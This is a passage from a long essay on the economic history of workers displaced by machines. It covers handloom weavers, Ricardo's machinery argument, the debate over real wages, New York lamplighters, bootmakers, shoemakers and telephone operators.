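Landes attributes the slow start to the weavers' "obstinacy and tenacity" in refusing to give up their independence for factory discipline, even for more money. This explanation has some merit. A weaver at home could decide when to start, and could talk or sing while he worked. E. P. Thompson describes whole families working together, with young children winding thread and older ones checking the cloth for faults. Going into a mill meant giving up that arrangement and working hours set by someone else. It also meant a loss of status, because people associated the early mills with pauper children.

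But many of the men were never offered factory work. Mill owners mainly wanted women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. By Allen's figures, a power-loom weaver, usually a woman, earned about 11 shillings a week in 1818, more than the average handloom weaver earned two years later. That did not help a man of 50 whom the mill would not hire. Weavers in upland villages might also live too far from a mill to walk there every day. Farm work was a poor alternative, especially for families who had lost the use of common land.

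Bythell says that few weavers left the trade until factory work of all kinds expanded in the cotton districts from the 1820s. Their numbers fell most steeply in the 1830s and 1840s, as the mills took on tens of thousands of people. This timing is good evidence against obstinacy as the main reason weavers stayed, because more factory jobs would have made little difference if they had simply hated factories.

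Male weavers often stayed at their looms while other members of their families moved into factory work. John Lyons, who studied weaving families in Lancashire, showed how they adapted to falling pay and that women and children made up most of the early factory workforce. A daughter's mill wage could pay for most of the family's food, which allowed her father to go on weaving for very little. His earnings alone are therefore a poor measure of how much the household had to live on.

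Most of these men had work, often far too much of it, but for 20 or 30 years they couldn't find other work as good as weaving had once been. Technological unemployment is therefore a slightly awkward name for what happened to them.

Weavers repeatedly asked Parliament for help. The committee of 1835 favoured a law to set minimum rates of pay, but the House of Commons rejected it. A royal commission then studied the subject for several years and reported in 1841 that the government could not raise the weavers' wages, and that weavers should leave the trade and keep their children out of it. This advice was sound for a boy of 12, but it assumed that his father could find other work.

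### Ricardo's machine

Ricardo changed his mind about machinery while the weavers' pay was collapsing. He had believed that workers, like everyone else, gained from machines through cheaper goods. If the stocking trade needed fewer people, he thought, its employers would use their capital to hire as many people to make something else. He described how those new jobs could fail to appear in "On Machinery", the 1821 chapter of his *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

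His argument is easier to follow with smaller numbers than he used. Suppose a farmer starts each year with 100 sacks of grain and pays 100 workers one sack each. They grow 120 sacks. The farmer keeps 100 for next year's wages and has 20 left as profit.

One year he sets half of the workers to build a machine, and the other 50 grow only 60 sacks. After taking his usual 20 for himself, he has 40 left for wages, so he can employ only 40 people the next year. With the machine, however, those 40 people grow 65 sacks:

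| | Before the machine | With the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 40 |
| Harvest (sacks) | 120 | 65 |
| Wages (sacks) | 100 | 40 |
| Profit (sacks) | 20 | 25 |

The farmer is better off with the machine and so has good reason to build it, even though the harvest has fallen by nearly half and 60 people have lost their jobs. In Ricardo's own version, an employer's fund for wages falls from £13,000 to £5,500 while his profit stays at £2,000. Ricardo concluded that workers' belief that machinery often harmed them did not rest on "prejudice and error".

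He also explained how the jobs could come back. The farmer can now save 5 sacks a year without eating any less. If he uses them to hire people on the old terms, and also saves the profit on their work, he will employ 100 people again after about seven years. Ricardo expected such savings to replace the lost wages fairly soon. He added that employers usually introduce machines gradually and tend to pay for them out of new savings rather than money they would have spent on wages. The example therefore shows that a machine *can* reduce the demand for labour, but gives little indication of how often this happens.

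Freni and Salvadori's *Ricardo on Machinery* finds that the example is logically sound, but only under particular assumptions. It works if the machine produces something that other industries don't need as an input, such as a luxury, or if it is a farming machine that changes nothing on the poorest land in use.

The economist Nassau Senior, later a member of the commission on the weavers, attacked the argument in his *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830). He pointed out that Ricardo's example requires total output to fall. Cotton output instead rose after the power loom came into use, with cloth made for British buyers increasing from 227 million yards a year in 1816–20 to 400 million in 1824–28.

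Senior was right about cotton, but the growth in output did not help the handloom weavers, because a machine could do the same task more cheaply. This can happen even in a fast-growing industry. Another of Ricardo's examples is closer to their case. A farmer replaces 50 of his 100 men with horses and feeds the horses on what those men used to eat. The farm can then produce more than before without employing the 50 men again.

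Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that the weavers' distress changed Ricardo's mind. He had rejected a similar argument that the economist John Barton put to him in 1817. In 1819 he entered Parliament and joined a committee on poor relief. That August, troops broke up a huge meeting for political reform in Manchester, where many people were angry about weavers' pay. Ricardo published the chapter in 1821. The timing fits, but the evidence is circumstantial. The chapter does not mention the handloom weavers or the power loom, and Acemoglu and Johnson acknowledge that nobody has identified the moment he changed his mind.

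### Engels' pause

A trade of 240,000 people could be ruined while most workers did well, so the weavers' losses don't settle whether British workers as a whole gained from industrialisation. Historians have argued about that for more than a century.

The most widely used estimate comes from *Pessimism Perpetuated* (Feinstein, 1998), which found that the standard of living of an average working-class family improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Feinstein estimated manual workers' earnings, compared them with the cost of living, and adjusted for unemployment, the number of children and other dependants, and the costs of living in towns.

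Output grew much faster. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, set Feinstein's wages beside estimates of national output and found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12%. He named the gap after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in a book of 1845. Allen gives these average rates of growth per year:

| Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
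|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

The pause in wage growth was most severe between 1800 and 1830. Someone who started work in 1800 could have worked for 30 years in a steadily growing economy without seeing average wages rise.

Allen estimates that most of the difference went to profits, which rose from about 20% of national income in the late 18th century to over 40% in the mid-19th. The share paid as wages fell from about 60% to half, and the share paid to landowners as rent also fell.

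Allen argues that wages lagged behind output because Britain had too little capital for industry's large needs. New technology required mills and machines, and the workers needed houses and streets. In his account, the shortage raised the return on capital, which increased inequality. Workers had almost nothing left to save, so new investment had to come from the owners of capital and land, who reinvested part of their rising profits. By about the middle of the nineteenth century, this investment had built up enough capital for wages to start keeping up with output, and inequality stopped rising.

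Allen's mathematical model of this process reproduces both the pause and the later rise in wages. This gives his explanation some support, but less than it might seem, because he chose the rate of technical progress to make the model match national output and fitted the model to the shares of wages, profits and rent in 1770 and 1860. Other explanations might fit the years between just as well. He also calculated profits by subtracting wages and rent from national output, so if Feinstein's wage estimates are too low, Allen's profit estimates are too high.

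### Three measures of the same wages

The economic historian Gregory Clark thinks that Feinstein's wages are indeed too low. He argues that workers gained more from the Industrial Revolution than the owners of capital did. Acemoglu and Johnson compare the growth in real wages between 1815 and 1851 in the three main series:

| Series | Growth in real wages, 1815–51 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 21% |
| Allen | 25% |
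| Clark | 51% |

Feinstein, Allen and Clark agree fairly well about what workers were paid. Allen uses Feinstein's figures for money wages, and Clark's are similar. They disagree about prices. If a worker's pay stays the same, he can buy 25% more when prices drop by 20%, and 50% more when they drop by a third. So a modest disagreement about the cost of living after 1815 is enough to change the estimated growth in real wages from slow to rapid.

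Much of the argument is about how much workers spent on bread and how its price changed. Clark first assumed that bread took 18.5% of a working family's budget, while Feinstein put it at about 30%. Clark's figure was low partly because he had used a political pamphlet of 1734. He later dropped the pamphlet and moved much closer to Feinstein's figure. Clark also estimated the price of bread from the price of wheat, because he suspected that bakers had lowered the quality of their loaves, making the recorded bread prices misleading. Allen replied that the recorded prices were for a standard loaf whose quality was fixed by law, and that cheaper milling and more competition could explain why bread and wheat prices moved differently.

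Allen's *Pessimism Preserved* combines what he considers the best parts of Feinstein's and Clark's indexes, and the result is much closer to Feinstein's. Acemoglu and Johnson also prefer Allen's index. Allen is more convincing about bread because he has actual prices, while Clark has only an inference about quality. Still, Clark's series is a reason to be careful about precise claims for the years after 1815. Before then, all three series show real wages stagnating.

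An average also hides differences between workers. According to Allen's study of the weavers, real earnings in Lancashire around 1770 were similar for building labourers, farm labourers and handloom weavers. Building labourers' earnings then rose steadily, while farm labourers' hardly changed. By the mid-19th century, a building labourer earned three or four times as much as a handloom weaver. Allen thinks the ruin of weaving and other hand trades is the main reason historians still argue about living standards in this period.

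Ahnert, Griffin and Lawrence write in *Working with Machines* that fortunes varied greatly between regions, and that critics object to judging living standards by the wages of adult men alone. A family that lost the wife's income from spinning could become poorer even if her husband's wage rose slightly.

### Were technology and power to blame?

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers gained only when two conditions were met. The first was that the technology created enough work for them. Spinning machines initially did this by increasing the demand for weavers. The power loom created much less work because spinning, the other main stage of production, was already mechanised. Acemoglu and Johnson think technology became more favourable to workers with the railways in the 1830s, and especially after 1850, when industry needed many more people for new tasks such as design, repair and clerical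 work.

Second, workers needed enough power to claim a share of the gains. Fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, and the law restricted trade unions. Employers, however, could agree not to hire anyone who had left another mill in the area. Factory work also let them supervise workers much more closely. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore attribute the period's poor wages partly to technical progress and partly to choices about which machines to build and how to run the mills.

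The first part of this argument explains the weavers well, at least from the 1820s. The part about power is less convincing as an explanation of national wages, because real wages were growing steadily from the late 1830s, while most working men could not vote until 1867 or later. Allen's model produces the same turning point from the growth of capital alone, with no change in the workers' bargaining power. It is also doubtful that stronger unions could have done much for the weavers, since almost anyone could buy a loom and join the trade. The croppers lost their jobs even though they were well organised.

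Other historians put more weight on bad luck. The economic historian Joel Mokyr emphasises that war and poor harvests made food expensive, and that the population was growing faster than ever before. The Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, also kept food prices up until Parliament repealed them in 1846. Ricardo noted that peace could lower wages by sending soldiers back to compete for jobs. Allen suspects that such events were incidental because his model fits without them, but that doesn't prove the war had no effect.

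The war is a good explanation for the years up to 1815 and the slump just afterwards, but a worse one for the 1820s. Wages began to rise several years before the Corn Laws ended. The population grew throughout the pause, but it kept growing after wages had started to rise. None of the three can explain by itself why wages lagged behind output for so long, although together they probably made the pause worse.

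Bread prices, wars and harvests also can't explain why the weavers did so much worse than other workers. A building labourer in Lancashire faced the same conditions, and his real earnings rose.

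## Lamplighters after electric street lighting, 1880 to 1930

New York installed its first electric street lamps in 1880, and its last two gas lamplighters left the job in 1929. Most of the gas lamps disappeared in the last dozen of those years, fast enough that many men could have lost their jobs. The whole change took longer than most working lives, so a steadier pace could in principle have avoided dismissals entirely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and others have mentioned lamplighters in arguments about AI, but no known study follows what the men did afterwards. Most of the evidence comes from newspaper articles, local histories and counts of lamps.

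### How gas enlarged the job

Lighting the streets was at first a small job, and often part of another one. Bouman (1991), in *The "Good Lamp is the Best Police" Metaphor*, describes night watchmen in Louisville, Kentucky, who carried a ladder, scissors and a pot of lamp oil along with a pike and a rattle. Many lamps burned for only part of the year. In 1793 the English town of Northampton wanted someone to light its 324 lamps on 120 nights between September and April, according to a notice reproduced by the British Newspaper Archive.

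Gas was cheaper than oil, and cities wanted more light. Bouman explains that more people were working, shopping and going out after dark, that cities used bright streets to show they were not country towns, and that people believed lamps deterred crime. According to Today in Science History's *City Gas Lighting in New York* (1909), New York had 1,556 public oil lamps in 1809 and paid to light them for eight months of the year. By 1893 it had 26,500 gas lamps. The population had grown about as fast, so the number of lamps per person had not risen, but lamplighters had far more work.

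Lamplighters usually walked a fixed round twice a day. In Baltimore, a lamplighter rested his ladder on the crossbar of the post, climbed up, raised the glass globe, lit the lamp and went on to the next one. At dawn he went round again to put the lamps out. Lamplighters also cleaned and repaired the lamps. New Bedford Guide (2013), a local history of a Massachusetts whaling port, says that such tasks turned a few hours of lighting a day into a full-time job.

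In 1879, Baltimore had about 100 lamplighters for 5,845 lamps, or about 58 lamps each, according to *Lamplighters and Bigger Stories* (McCusker, 2021). By 1898 it had 147 lamplighters. They earned $32 a month, less than many labourers, but the work was steady and men competed for it.

### The lamp and the switch

Electric light spread slowly at first. In 1893 New York had only 1,500 electric street lamps, about 5% of the total, according to the University of Vermont's *Early Arc Lights*. Papers Past's *Lamplighters Gone*, an August 1929 newspaper article about the last two lamplighters, says that some 40,000 gas lamps had disappeared from the city in about a dozen years. New York therefore had more gas lamps around 1917 than in 1893, although it had become much larger in 1898 by merging with Brooklyn and other neighbouring areas.

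The first electric lamps needed regular visits too. Many were arc lamps, which made light by passing a current between two carbon rods. The rods burned away, so a worker called a trimmer went round replacing them, as Invention & Technology's *What Is This Man Up To?* describes. This new job didn't last long either, because cities largely abandoned arc lamps in the 1920s.

Workers also had to go round switching many of the early electric lamps on and off. This began to change in 1904, when it became possible to control New York's lamps from a substation, according to a 1924 *New York Times Magazine* article by Bertram Reinitz, quoted in Sunday Magazine's *The Descent of Lamp-Lighting* (2024). A lamplighter had to light half his lamps before the official time and half after it, but by 1929 one mechanic could turn on as many as 2,000 lamps with a flick of the hand, and he had other duties as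 well.

The new system also made faults easier to find. A current in a separate control wire kept the lamps off during the day, and they came on when the mechanic switched the current off. If a workman's pick broke the wire, more than 100 lamps could light up in daylight, and a policeman or passer-by would soon tell the company. By 1929, the substations controlled all but about 1,000 of Manhattan's more than 40,000 lamps. Of the exceptions, 500 were in Central Park, where each lamp had a clock that someone wound once a week.

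Clocks could also replace lamplighters on gas lamps. London began using them in 1910, according to *lighting up london for 200 years*, published by Centrica, which owns British Gas. Before then, a much larger team went round with long poles, but a clock needed winding only once a fortnight. The lamplighter's job therefore depended less on the lamp's fuel than on whether somebody had to visit it every evening. New York's lamplighters would probably have lost most of their work even if the city had kept its gas lamps.

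Growing demand for light did not preserve lamplighters' jobs. New York had 115,592 street lamps in 1928, four times as many as in 1893, though over a larger area. At Baltimore's old rate of 58 lamps per lamplighter, that many lamps would have required about 2,000 lamplighters. But electric lamps were lit by a switch, so adding more created almost no additional lighting work. The city spent nearly $5 million in 1928 on electricity and maintenance for its street lamps. Some of that money paid wages, but mostly for different jobs.

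### A man's job becomes a boy's

Hand-switched electric lamps made the lamplighter's job worth less even before central switching reached every street. Reinitz wrote that lighting a gas lamp took a "deft twist" of the stick, and that a man who had mastered it could support a family and even send his oldest son to high school. Electric lamps needed only the press of a button, and by 1924, he wrote, the son could do the lighting without missing school.

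In 1929 boys were still switching lamps on and off in a few poor streets on the Lower East Side. The electric company expected to control all the city's lamps centrally within two or three years, which would end the boys' work too. A count of everyone who lit street lamps in the 1920s would have included these boys and so understated how many men had lost their livelihoods.

Reinitz's tone was playful, and he may have exaggerated how good the old job was. The Baltimore lamplighter John Burgan had many children, and one of his descendants told McCusker that they were "the poorest family I ever knew". Lamplighters in New York may have earned more, but a lamplighter who moved to an ordinary labouring job did not necessarily lose income.

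### Strikes and smashed lamps

New York's lamplighters once numbered more than 500 and had their own union, which belonged to the American Federation of Labor, the country's main union federation. That number is believable because, at 58 lamps per man, the city would have needed about 460 lamplighters for its 26,500 gas lamps in 1893 and about 690 for its 40,000 around 1917.

On 24 April 1907 the lamplighters went on strike, leaving 25,000 gas lamps in Manhattan dark. The police received many complaints. By nine in the evening, the only bright public places were a few roads through Central Park that had electric lamps. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey describes the strike in *Learning From Automation Anxiety of the Past*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review.

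Frey uses the strike to introduce resistance to new technology, but does not say what the strikers wanted or whether they got it. They may simply have wanted more pay, since Manhattan still had plenty of gas lamps at the time and lamplighters had gone on strike long before electric light. In 1777, for example, a press gang forced a group of striking English lamplighters into the navy.

The 1907 strike shows how much power the lamplighters had while every lamp needed a visit. It also gave the city a reason to prefer lamps that worked without them, although there is no evidence that this influenced New York's decisions. A better example of resistance to electric light is Verviers, Belgium, where lamplighters smashed electric lamps after the town announced that it would replace gas.

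### How fast the jobs went

The attrition test is hard to apply to New York because the only headcounts are an undated "more than 500 men" and the last two lamplighters in 1929. The number of lamps suggests that employment may have peaked quite late. If the city still had 500 lamplighters around 1917 and careers lasted 40 years, attrition would have removed about 150 of them by 1929. The other 350 would have left early, moved to other work with the same employer, or lost their jobs.

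The decline looks more gradual if employment peaked earlier. If the 500 were at work in 1907 and nobody was hired after that, about 275 of them would have left through attrition by 1929. Frey says that people who became lamplighters in 1907 were unlucky, and the dates support this, since someone who started at 20 that year was only 42 when the last gas rounds ended.

But lamplighting may not have been a job for life. In Baltimore the mayor appointed only loyal party men as lamplighters, on the recommendation of ward bosses, who organised the party's supporters in each district. A lamplighter who fell out with his ward boss could presumably lose his job whatever kind of lamp the city used. If New York's lamplighters typically stayed for 12 years, the trade could have disappeared between 1917 and 1929 without any dismissals, but nobody has published figures on how long they stayed.

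### What became of the men

The best evidence on what lamplighters did next comes from Baltimore, where, according to McCusker, many stayed on to maintain the electric lamps. Few displaced workers could hope for a new job so similar to their old one. The men knew the streets and were used to ladders, and the local utility, Baltimore Gas and Electric, supplied both gas and electricity.

The change was also slow there. A 1930 photograph shows a group of lamplighters with the bicycles they used on longer rounds. One of them, William Charles Taylor, born in 1861, received the picture as a gift when he retired, so he worked until he was nearly 70. Another, Charles John Murphy, born in 1862, was a ward boss. The city apparently still had 17,000 gas lamps at the end of the Second World War, and the mayor put out the last one in a ceremony in 1957.

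McCusker relied partly on information from the company and from lamplighters' descendants. Men who stayed until retirement are more likely to appear in a company photograph than men who left after a few years, so "many" could mean most of the lamplighters or a small minority. It is also unclear what Taylor lived on after he retired, or whether other lamplighters had pensions.

During the First World War, Baltimore used Boy Scouts to light its lamps because men who could do more demanding work had taken other jobs. This suggests that lamplighters who wanted to leave could find other work then. If the same was true in New York, men who lost their rounds in 1917 or 1918 had a good chance of finding work.

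The last two New York lamplighters were less fortunate. According to the 1929 article, they "gloomily surrendered" their lighting poles and began to look for other jobs. The article suggested that Paris or London might have openings for experienced lamplighters, but the two men weren't interested. The Great Depression began soon afterward. The article did not name the men, and what happened to them is unknown.

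### Too few for the census tables

National statistics are little help in counting lamplighters. IPUMS's *1920 Occupation Codes* shows no separate heading for them in the American census classification for 1910 and 1920, although lighthouse keepers and fortune tellers each had one. The published tables of the 1931 census of England and Wales, reproduced in PastPlace's *1931 Census of England and Wales*, also have no separate line for lamplighters, although they list 6,228 chimney sweeps and 886 hand knitters. The clerks presumably counted lamplighters in a larger group.

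In 1898 Baltimore had about one lamplighter for every 3,500 residents. At that rate, the whole United States would have had about 22,000, less than one in a thousand of the country's workers. The true number must have been much lower, because most Americans lived in the countryside, where there were few street lamps. New York's 500 lamplighters would have been about one in 98,000 of the 48.8 million workers the US Census Bureau counted in 1930.

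Losing even 22,000 jobs would have raised the national unemployment rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the low unemployment of the mid-1920s cannot show that the lamplighters found other work.

### The lamps that remain

Some gas street lighting survives. New York has two gas street lamps, both official landmarks since 1997. London has about 1,300, according to the National Gas Museum's *London's Gas Lamps*, and other places in Britain, including Nottingham and Malvern, have smaller networks. Some people like the soft light enough to fight for it, and The Star's *Shine on* (2022) reports on campaigners who saved London's historic lamps.

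These lamps provide very few jobs. In 2015, five of British Gas's 30,000 employees looked after the 1,500 in London, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2015). That was 300 lamps each, about five times as many as a Baltimore lamplighter had in 1879. Half the lamps had clocks that needed winding every 14 days and the rest had battery timers, according to Taipei Times (2015), so the five did not go round every evening.

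Garry Usher, the head of the team, was installing central heating when British Gas assigned him to the lamps. He had no lamplighters in his family, and he nearly laughed at his boss because he thought London had gone electric long ago. The job appealed to him partly because it left his Saturdays free for rugby.

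## Bootmakers and telephone operators: studies that follow workers through the census

No record shows what became of most of New York's lamplighters or the copyists of Genoa. The evidence is much better for English bootmakers, American shoemakers and American telephone operators, because machines reached their trades after censuses had begun recording people's names, ages and jobs. Three recent studies use these records to follow both workers already in these trades and new entrants, and their findings differ on how much the existing workers suffered.

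### Finding the same person ten years later

The census gave nobody an identity number, so to follow an American shoemaker from 1860 to 1870, a researcher looks through the 1870 returns for a man with the same name, born in the same state in about the same year. The search may turn up the wrong man, or nobody at all if the shoemaker died or a census taker misspelled his name.

A wrong match usually looks like a change of job, because a stranger with the same name probably isn't a shoemaker. If 40% of shoemakers really left the trade but one match in ten is wrong, about 46% will seem to have left. Wrong matches affect other trades too, so they distort the results less when a study compares shoemakers with other workers traced in the same way.

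Missed matches are a problem if the people a researcher can find differ from those who can't be found. Cockriel (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the 19th Century United States*, traced 30,126 shoemakers from 1860 to 1870 and 1880, or 23% of the total. The main method also used details of each man's household, which could over-represent men who stayed with their families. Cockriel therefore repeated the analysis with a stricter set of matches, based only on names, ages and birthplaces, and with another that drew on family trees, and found similar results.

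Women are harder to trace because most of them changed their surname when they married. A search for a woman's maiden name would miss her and might find another woman with the same first name who had married into that surname. To trace telephone operators, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used FamilySearch, a website where people build family trees and attach census records to their ancestors. This let them follow about 17% of the operators of 1920 to the next census. Women with descendants are more likely to appear in a family tree, so Feigenbaum and Gross gave extra weight to the kinds of women who were harder to trace, though weighting can't correct for differences that the census didn't record.

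### English bootmakers, 1851 to 1911

In 1851 England had about 220,000 bootmakers, or one worker in thirty, according to Platypus Economics. Organised bootmakers kept out sewing machines that could stitch boot leather in 1855, but manufacturers had begun using them by 1858. Workers with the new equipment could produce more than four times as much as those without it.

Census clerks sorted jobs into about 800 categories, so people who sewed boots by hand and people who ran machines both counted as bootmakers. The returns kept each person's own description of the work, such as "boot and shoe binder". Vipond used these descriptions to recover about 15,000 categories, according to the Economic History Society.

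The number of bootmakers hardly changed and was still about 213,000 in 1911. But roughly two-thirds of the old craft jobs had gone, including those of cordwainers, who made shoes by hand. According to Marginal Revolution, Vipond's totals were 152,000 craft jobs lost and 144,000 new jobs. The new jobs were mainly for machinists, riveters and machine operators, but also for foremen, clerks and wholesalers.

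The craft's slow decline supports Vipond's finding that it shrank mainly because young men stopped entering it, not because working bootmakers lost their jobs. If careers lasted 40 years, attrition alone would have emptied the craft by 1891, yet a third of its jobs remained in 1911. Most craft bootmakers could have finished their careers before their jobs disappeared.

Although the number of bootmakers held steady, young people had fewer chances to enter the trade. England's population almost doubled between 1851 and 1911, so bootmaking would have needed over 400,000 workers to keep its share of the workforce. Many men who would once have learned the craft must have done something else. The British census didn't ask about pay, so it can't show directly whether these men were better or worse off.

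The evidence is less reassuring for the hand-sewing binders, who were mostly women. Nearly every county lost 90% of its binders, and Vipond's 2020 summary describes their numbers as dropping "precipitously" after 1858. Attrition alone would take 36 years to shrink a trade that much. The summary also gave a preliminary estimate that about 30,000 female bootmakers had experienced technological unemployment. The later finding about incumbents contradicts that estimate, at least for the trade as a whole, but the drop in young men entering the trade doesn't explain the loss of women's jobs.

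### American shoemakers and the McKay stitcher

In the 1850s American manufacturers began to sew the uppers of shoes by machine, but a skilled man still needed hours to attach the sole. Lyman Blake invented a machine for the job in 1858 and sold the patent to a businessman, Gordon McKay. Manufacturers started using the McKay stitcher in 1861. With it, a less skilled worker could sew soles 60 times as fast as a shoemaker working by hand.

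McKay leased the machines, at first mainly to people he or Blake knew, for a royalty on every pair of shoes. In 1870 there were only about 700 machines, in 15 counties, and over half were in Massachusetts. Yet by 1871 they were sewing about 40% of the shoes made in the United States, and the railways carried these shoes to customers who had previously bought from a local shoemaker.

Some shoemakers therefore faced much more competition than others. Cockriel measures a county's exposure by adding up *M*/*τ*^*θ* for every other county, where *M* is the number of McKay stitchers in the other county, *τ* is the cost of shipping goods from there, and *θ* measures how sharply trade falls as shipping costs rise. The most exposed county was Suffolk, which contains Boston, while most of Iowa had almost none.

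Boston and Iowa differed in many other ways, so Cockriel also compares shoemakers with other craftsmen in the same places, such as carpenters and tailors. The growth of cities and factories affected all these trades. If shoemakers left their occupation more often than other craftsmen, and the gap was wider in exposed counties, the machine is a likely cause.

About half of the other craftsmen changed occupation between 1860 and 1870. Shoemakers were 7.6 percentage points more likely to do so for each standard deviation (a measure of spread) in exposure. By that estimate, the likelihood was 19 points higher in Suffolk than in a county with almost no exposure.

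In the counties with machines, about 19% of the shoemakers were working in shoe factories by 1870, usually for less than they could previously have earned making shoes by hand. They were also more likely to become labourers or farmers. They were no more likely than other craftsmen to move over 100 miles away or to have no occupation. Most therefore had a new job, though it was often a worse one.

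By 1880, the most exposed shoemakers were in occupations that paid about 2.5–4.5% less. This measure is rough because it uses one typical wage for everyone in an occupation. The American census also recorded property in 1860 and 1870, and those figures suggest greater harm. Among shoemakers who reported any property, the most exposed had about 15% less in 1870 than the least exposed, a gap equal to 1.3 years of a shoemaker's average wage.

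Shoemakers in the exposed counties were already leaving the trade faster in the 1850s, before the machine arrived, which weakens the evidence. Employers in Massachusetts had begun to divide the work into simpler tasks. When Cockriel leaves out Massachusetts, the earlier trend disappears and the effect on leaving the trade falls from 7.6 points to 5, but the effect on property stays the same. The machine still seems to have harmed shoemakers, though probably by less than the main estimate.

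Fewer sons also followed their fathers into the trade. Of shoemakers' sons in the 1850 census who had jobs in 1860, 29% were shoemakers. Ten years later the figure for the next group was 15% or less. Sons from the most exposed counties were less likely to be full-time students in 1880, and in 1880 and 1900 their occupations paid up to 7.6% less.

Cockriel estimates that the most exposed shoemakers lost 2.2 years of wages and that their children lost 2.5 years. Cockriel used a model to infer these losses from how many people left the trade, so the estimates are less certain than the figures for jobs and property.

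### Why the two shoe studies differ

The American machine spread much faster, reaching 40% of national footwear output in ten years, whereas England's craft jobs disappeared over 60 years. Brooker, in *The transformation of the small master economy*, a thesis on the Northampton shoe trade, calls English footwear an important case of "late industrial transformation". An American shoemaker who was 30 in 1861 had most of his career ahead of him when the competition became severe.

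Rising demand also failed to protect the Americans' jobs in the short run. Between 1860 and 1870, Massachusetts nearly doubled the number of shoes it produced, and the factory price fell by 37%. Taken at face value, these figures give an elasticity of about 1.4, which by Bessen's rule should have added jobs, but employment fell by 25%. The labour needed for each pair had dropped by about 61%. The price fell much less, partly because manufacturers, like the glove-makers in the earlier example, still had to pay for leather.

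Part of the difference comes from the dates. Employment in the whole American shoe industry fell from 123,000 in 1860 to 87,000 in 1870, then recovered to 115,000 in 1880. Over the full two decades it fell by 7%, not much more than the 3% fall in England between 1851 and 1911. But the recovery was mostly in factories, which hired younger people.

The two studies also measure harm differently. Cockriel can detect shoemakers who left for worse jobs or lost property, even if nobody dismissed them. The English returns would not show whether a bootmaker who stayed in the trade was earning less. Vipond's finding is therefore good evidence against mass dismissals, but weaker evidence that existing bootmakers kept their standard of living.

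Differences between the countries may matter too. The Civil War disrupted American lives and brought large army orders for shoes just as the machine arrived, although the results are similar when Cockriel leaves out the South. Speed is probably the main reason more incumbents left the trade in America, but the two studies can't separate its effect from those of other differences. Applying Cockriel's method to the English returns would show how much of the difference is real.

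### Telephone operators already at work

Telephone operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Dial telephones let callers make the connection themselves through mechanical switches. AT&T, which ran most of the American network and was the country's largest employer, began to replace operators around 1919 and finished in 1978, nearly a century after mechanical switching was invented. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) try to explain this delay in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*. But in a smaller city, the change to dial usually happened all at once, on a date that newspapers announced in advance.

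Similar cities often switched to dial at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, did so in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not until March 1939. In their 2024 study, Feigenbaum and Gross collected the dates of these switches from company records and newspapers. They focused on 2,845 cities with up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940.

They followed women who were operators in 1920 to the 1930 census, and women who were operators in 1930 to the 1940 census. They compared each operator with working women of about the same age, race and marital status in her neighbourhood, and checked whether operators fared worse relative to these neighbours in cities that had switched to dial.

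Ten years later, the operators in those cities were 8 percentage points less likely to be working as operators for a telephone company. About a third of those who would otherwise have stayed had left. Very few moved to other telephone jobs or to the private switchboards of hotels and offices.

Women who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job than they would have been without the switch. The effect on younger operators was smaller and less certain. Among operators of all ages who still worked, about 10% more had moved to a lower-paid kind of job than would have without the switch. Their occupations typically paid about 5% less than they would otherwise have earned.

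These averages probably understate the harm to women who were still operators when their city switched. Turnover reached 40% a year, and the study counts a woman as affected if she was an operator in 1920 and her city switched at any time before 1930. Someone who quit in 1921 to get married would be included even if the machines came in 1929.

A government survey published in 1933 covered 78 operators who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year later, the telephone company had taken back 18 of them and 33 had found work elsewhere, mostly in shops, offices and private switchboards. The other 27, about a third, were in neither group. Many of those with new jobs had been unemployed for a time and were earning less.

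### Young women who came after the dial

The number of young operators fell by 50–80% as soon as a city switched. Yet the share of young, white, American-born women with jobs did not fall. The estimated change was a rise of 0.03 percentage points, compared with a loss of 0.66 points in operator jobs. The margin of error is about 0.8 points either way, so the estimate alone can't rule out that none of the lost jobs was replaced. But other occupations did grow, as these estimated changes in young women's jobs show:

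| Percentage points of those working | Aged 16–20 | Aged 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typists and secretaries | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Restaurant workers | +1.20 | +0.44 |

Young women entering the workforce did much better than those already working as telephone operators. Women in their early twenties often found office jobs that paid about as much as operating. Teenagers were more likely to become waitresses, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2%.

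Most of the growth in secretarial work was in local industries that hadn't employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that employers found new uses for the young women who were now available, such as taking notes for doctors. This is plausible but hard to prove. Cheaper telephone calls didn't create the new jobs, because telephone companies usually raised their charges after a switch. The wage data are too imprecise to rule out a pay cut of up to 10%. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and places that the Great Depression had hit hard.

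### Who got the new jobs, and where

Even when a trade gains almost as many jobs as it loses, the new jobs can be too far away for the workers who lost the old ones. In England, Northamptonshire and Leicestershire each gained more than 30,000 bootmakers between 1851 and 1911. Since the national total fell by about 7,000, the rest of the country must have lost at least 67,000. A binder in Devon could have become a sewing machinist, but she would probably have had to move to the Midlands. A married woman could hardly do that unless her husband also found work there.

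In America the new shoe factories opened the trade to poorer families. Among young people who had entered it by 1860, the typical father owned 40% more property than the fathers of those in other industries. Among those who had entered by 1880, he owned 50% less. This helped people whom the craft had largely shut out, but not the shoemakers' own sons, who mostly ended up in lower-paid work. Few of the sons got the better new jobs either. In 1870 the shoe industry and McKay's company together employed only 84 machinists, compared with a fall of more than 35,000 in shoe industry employment.

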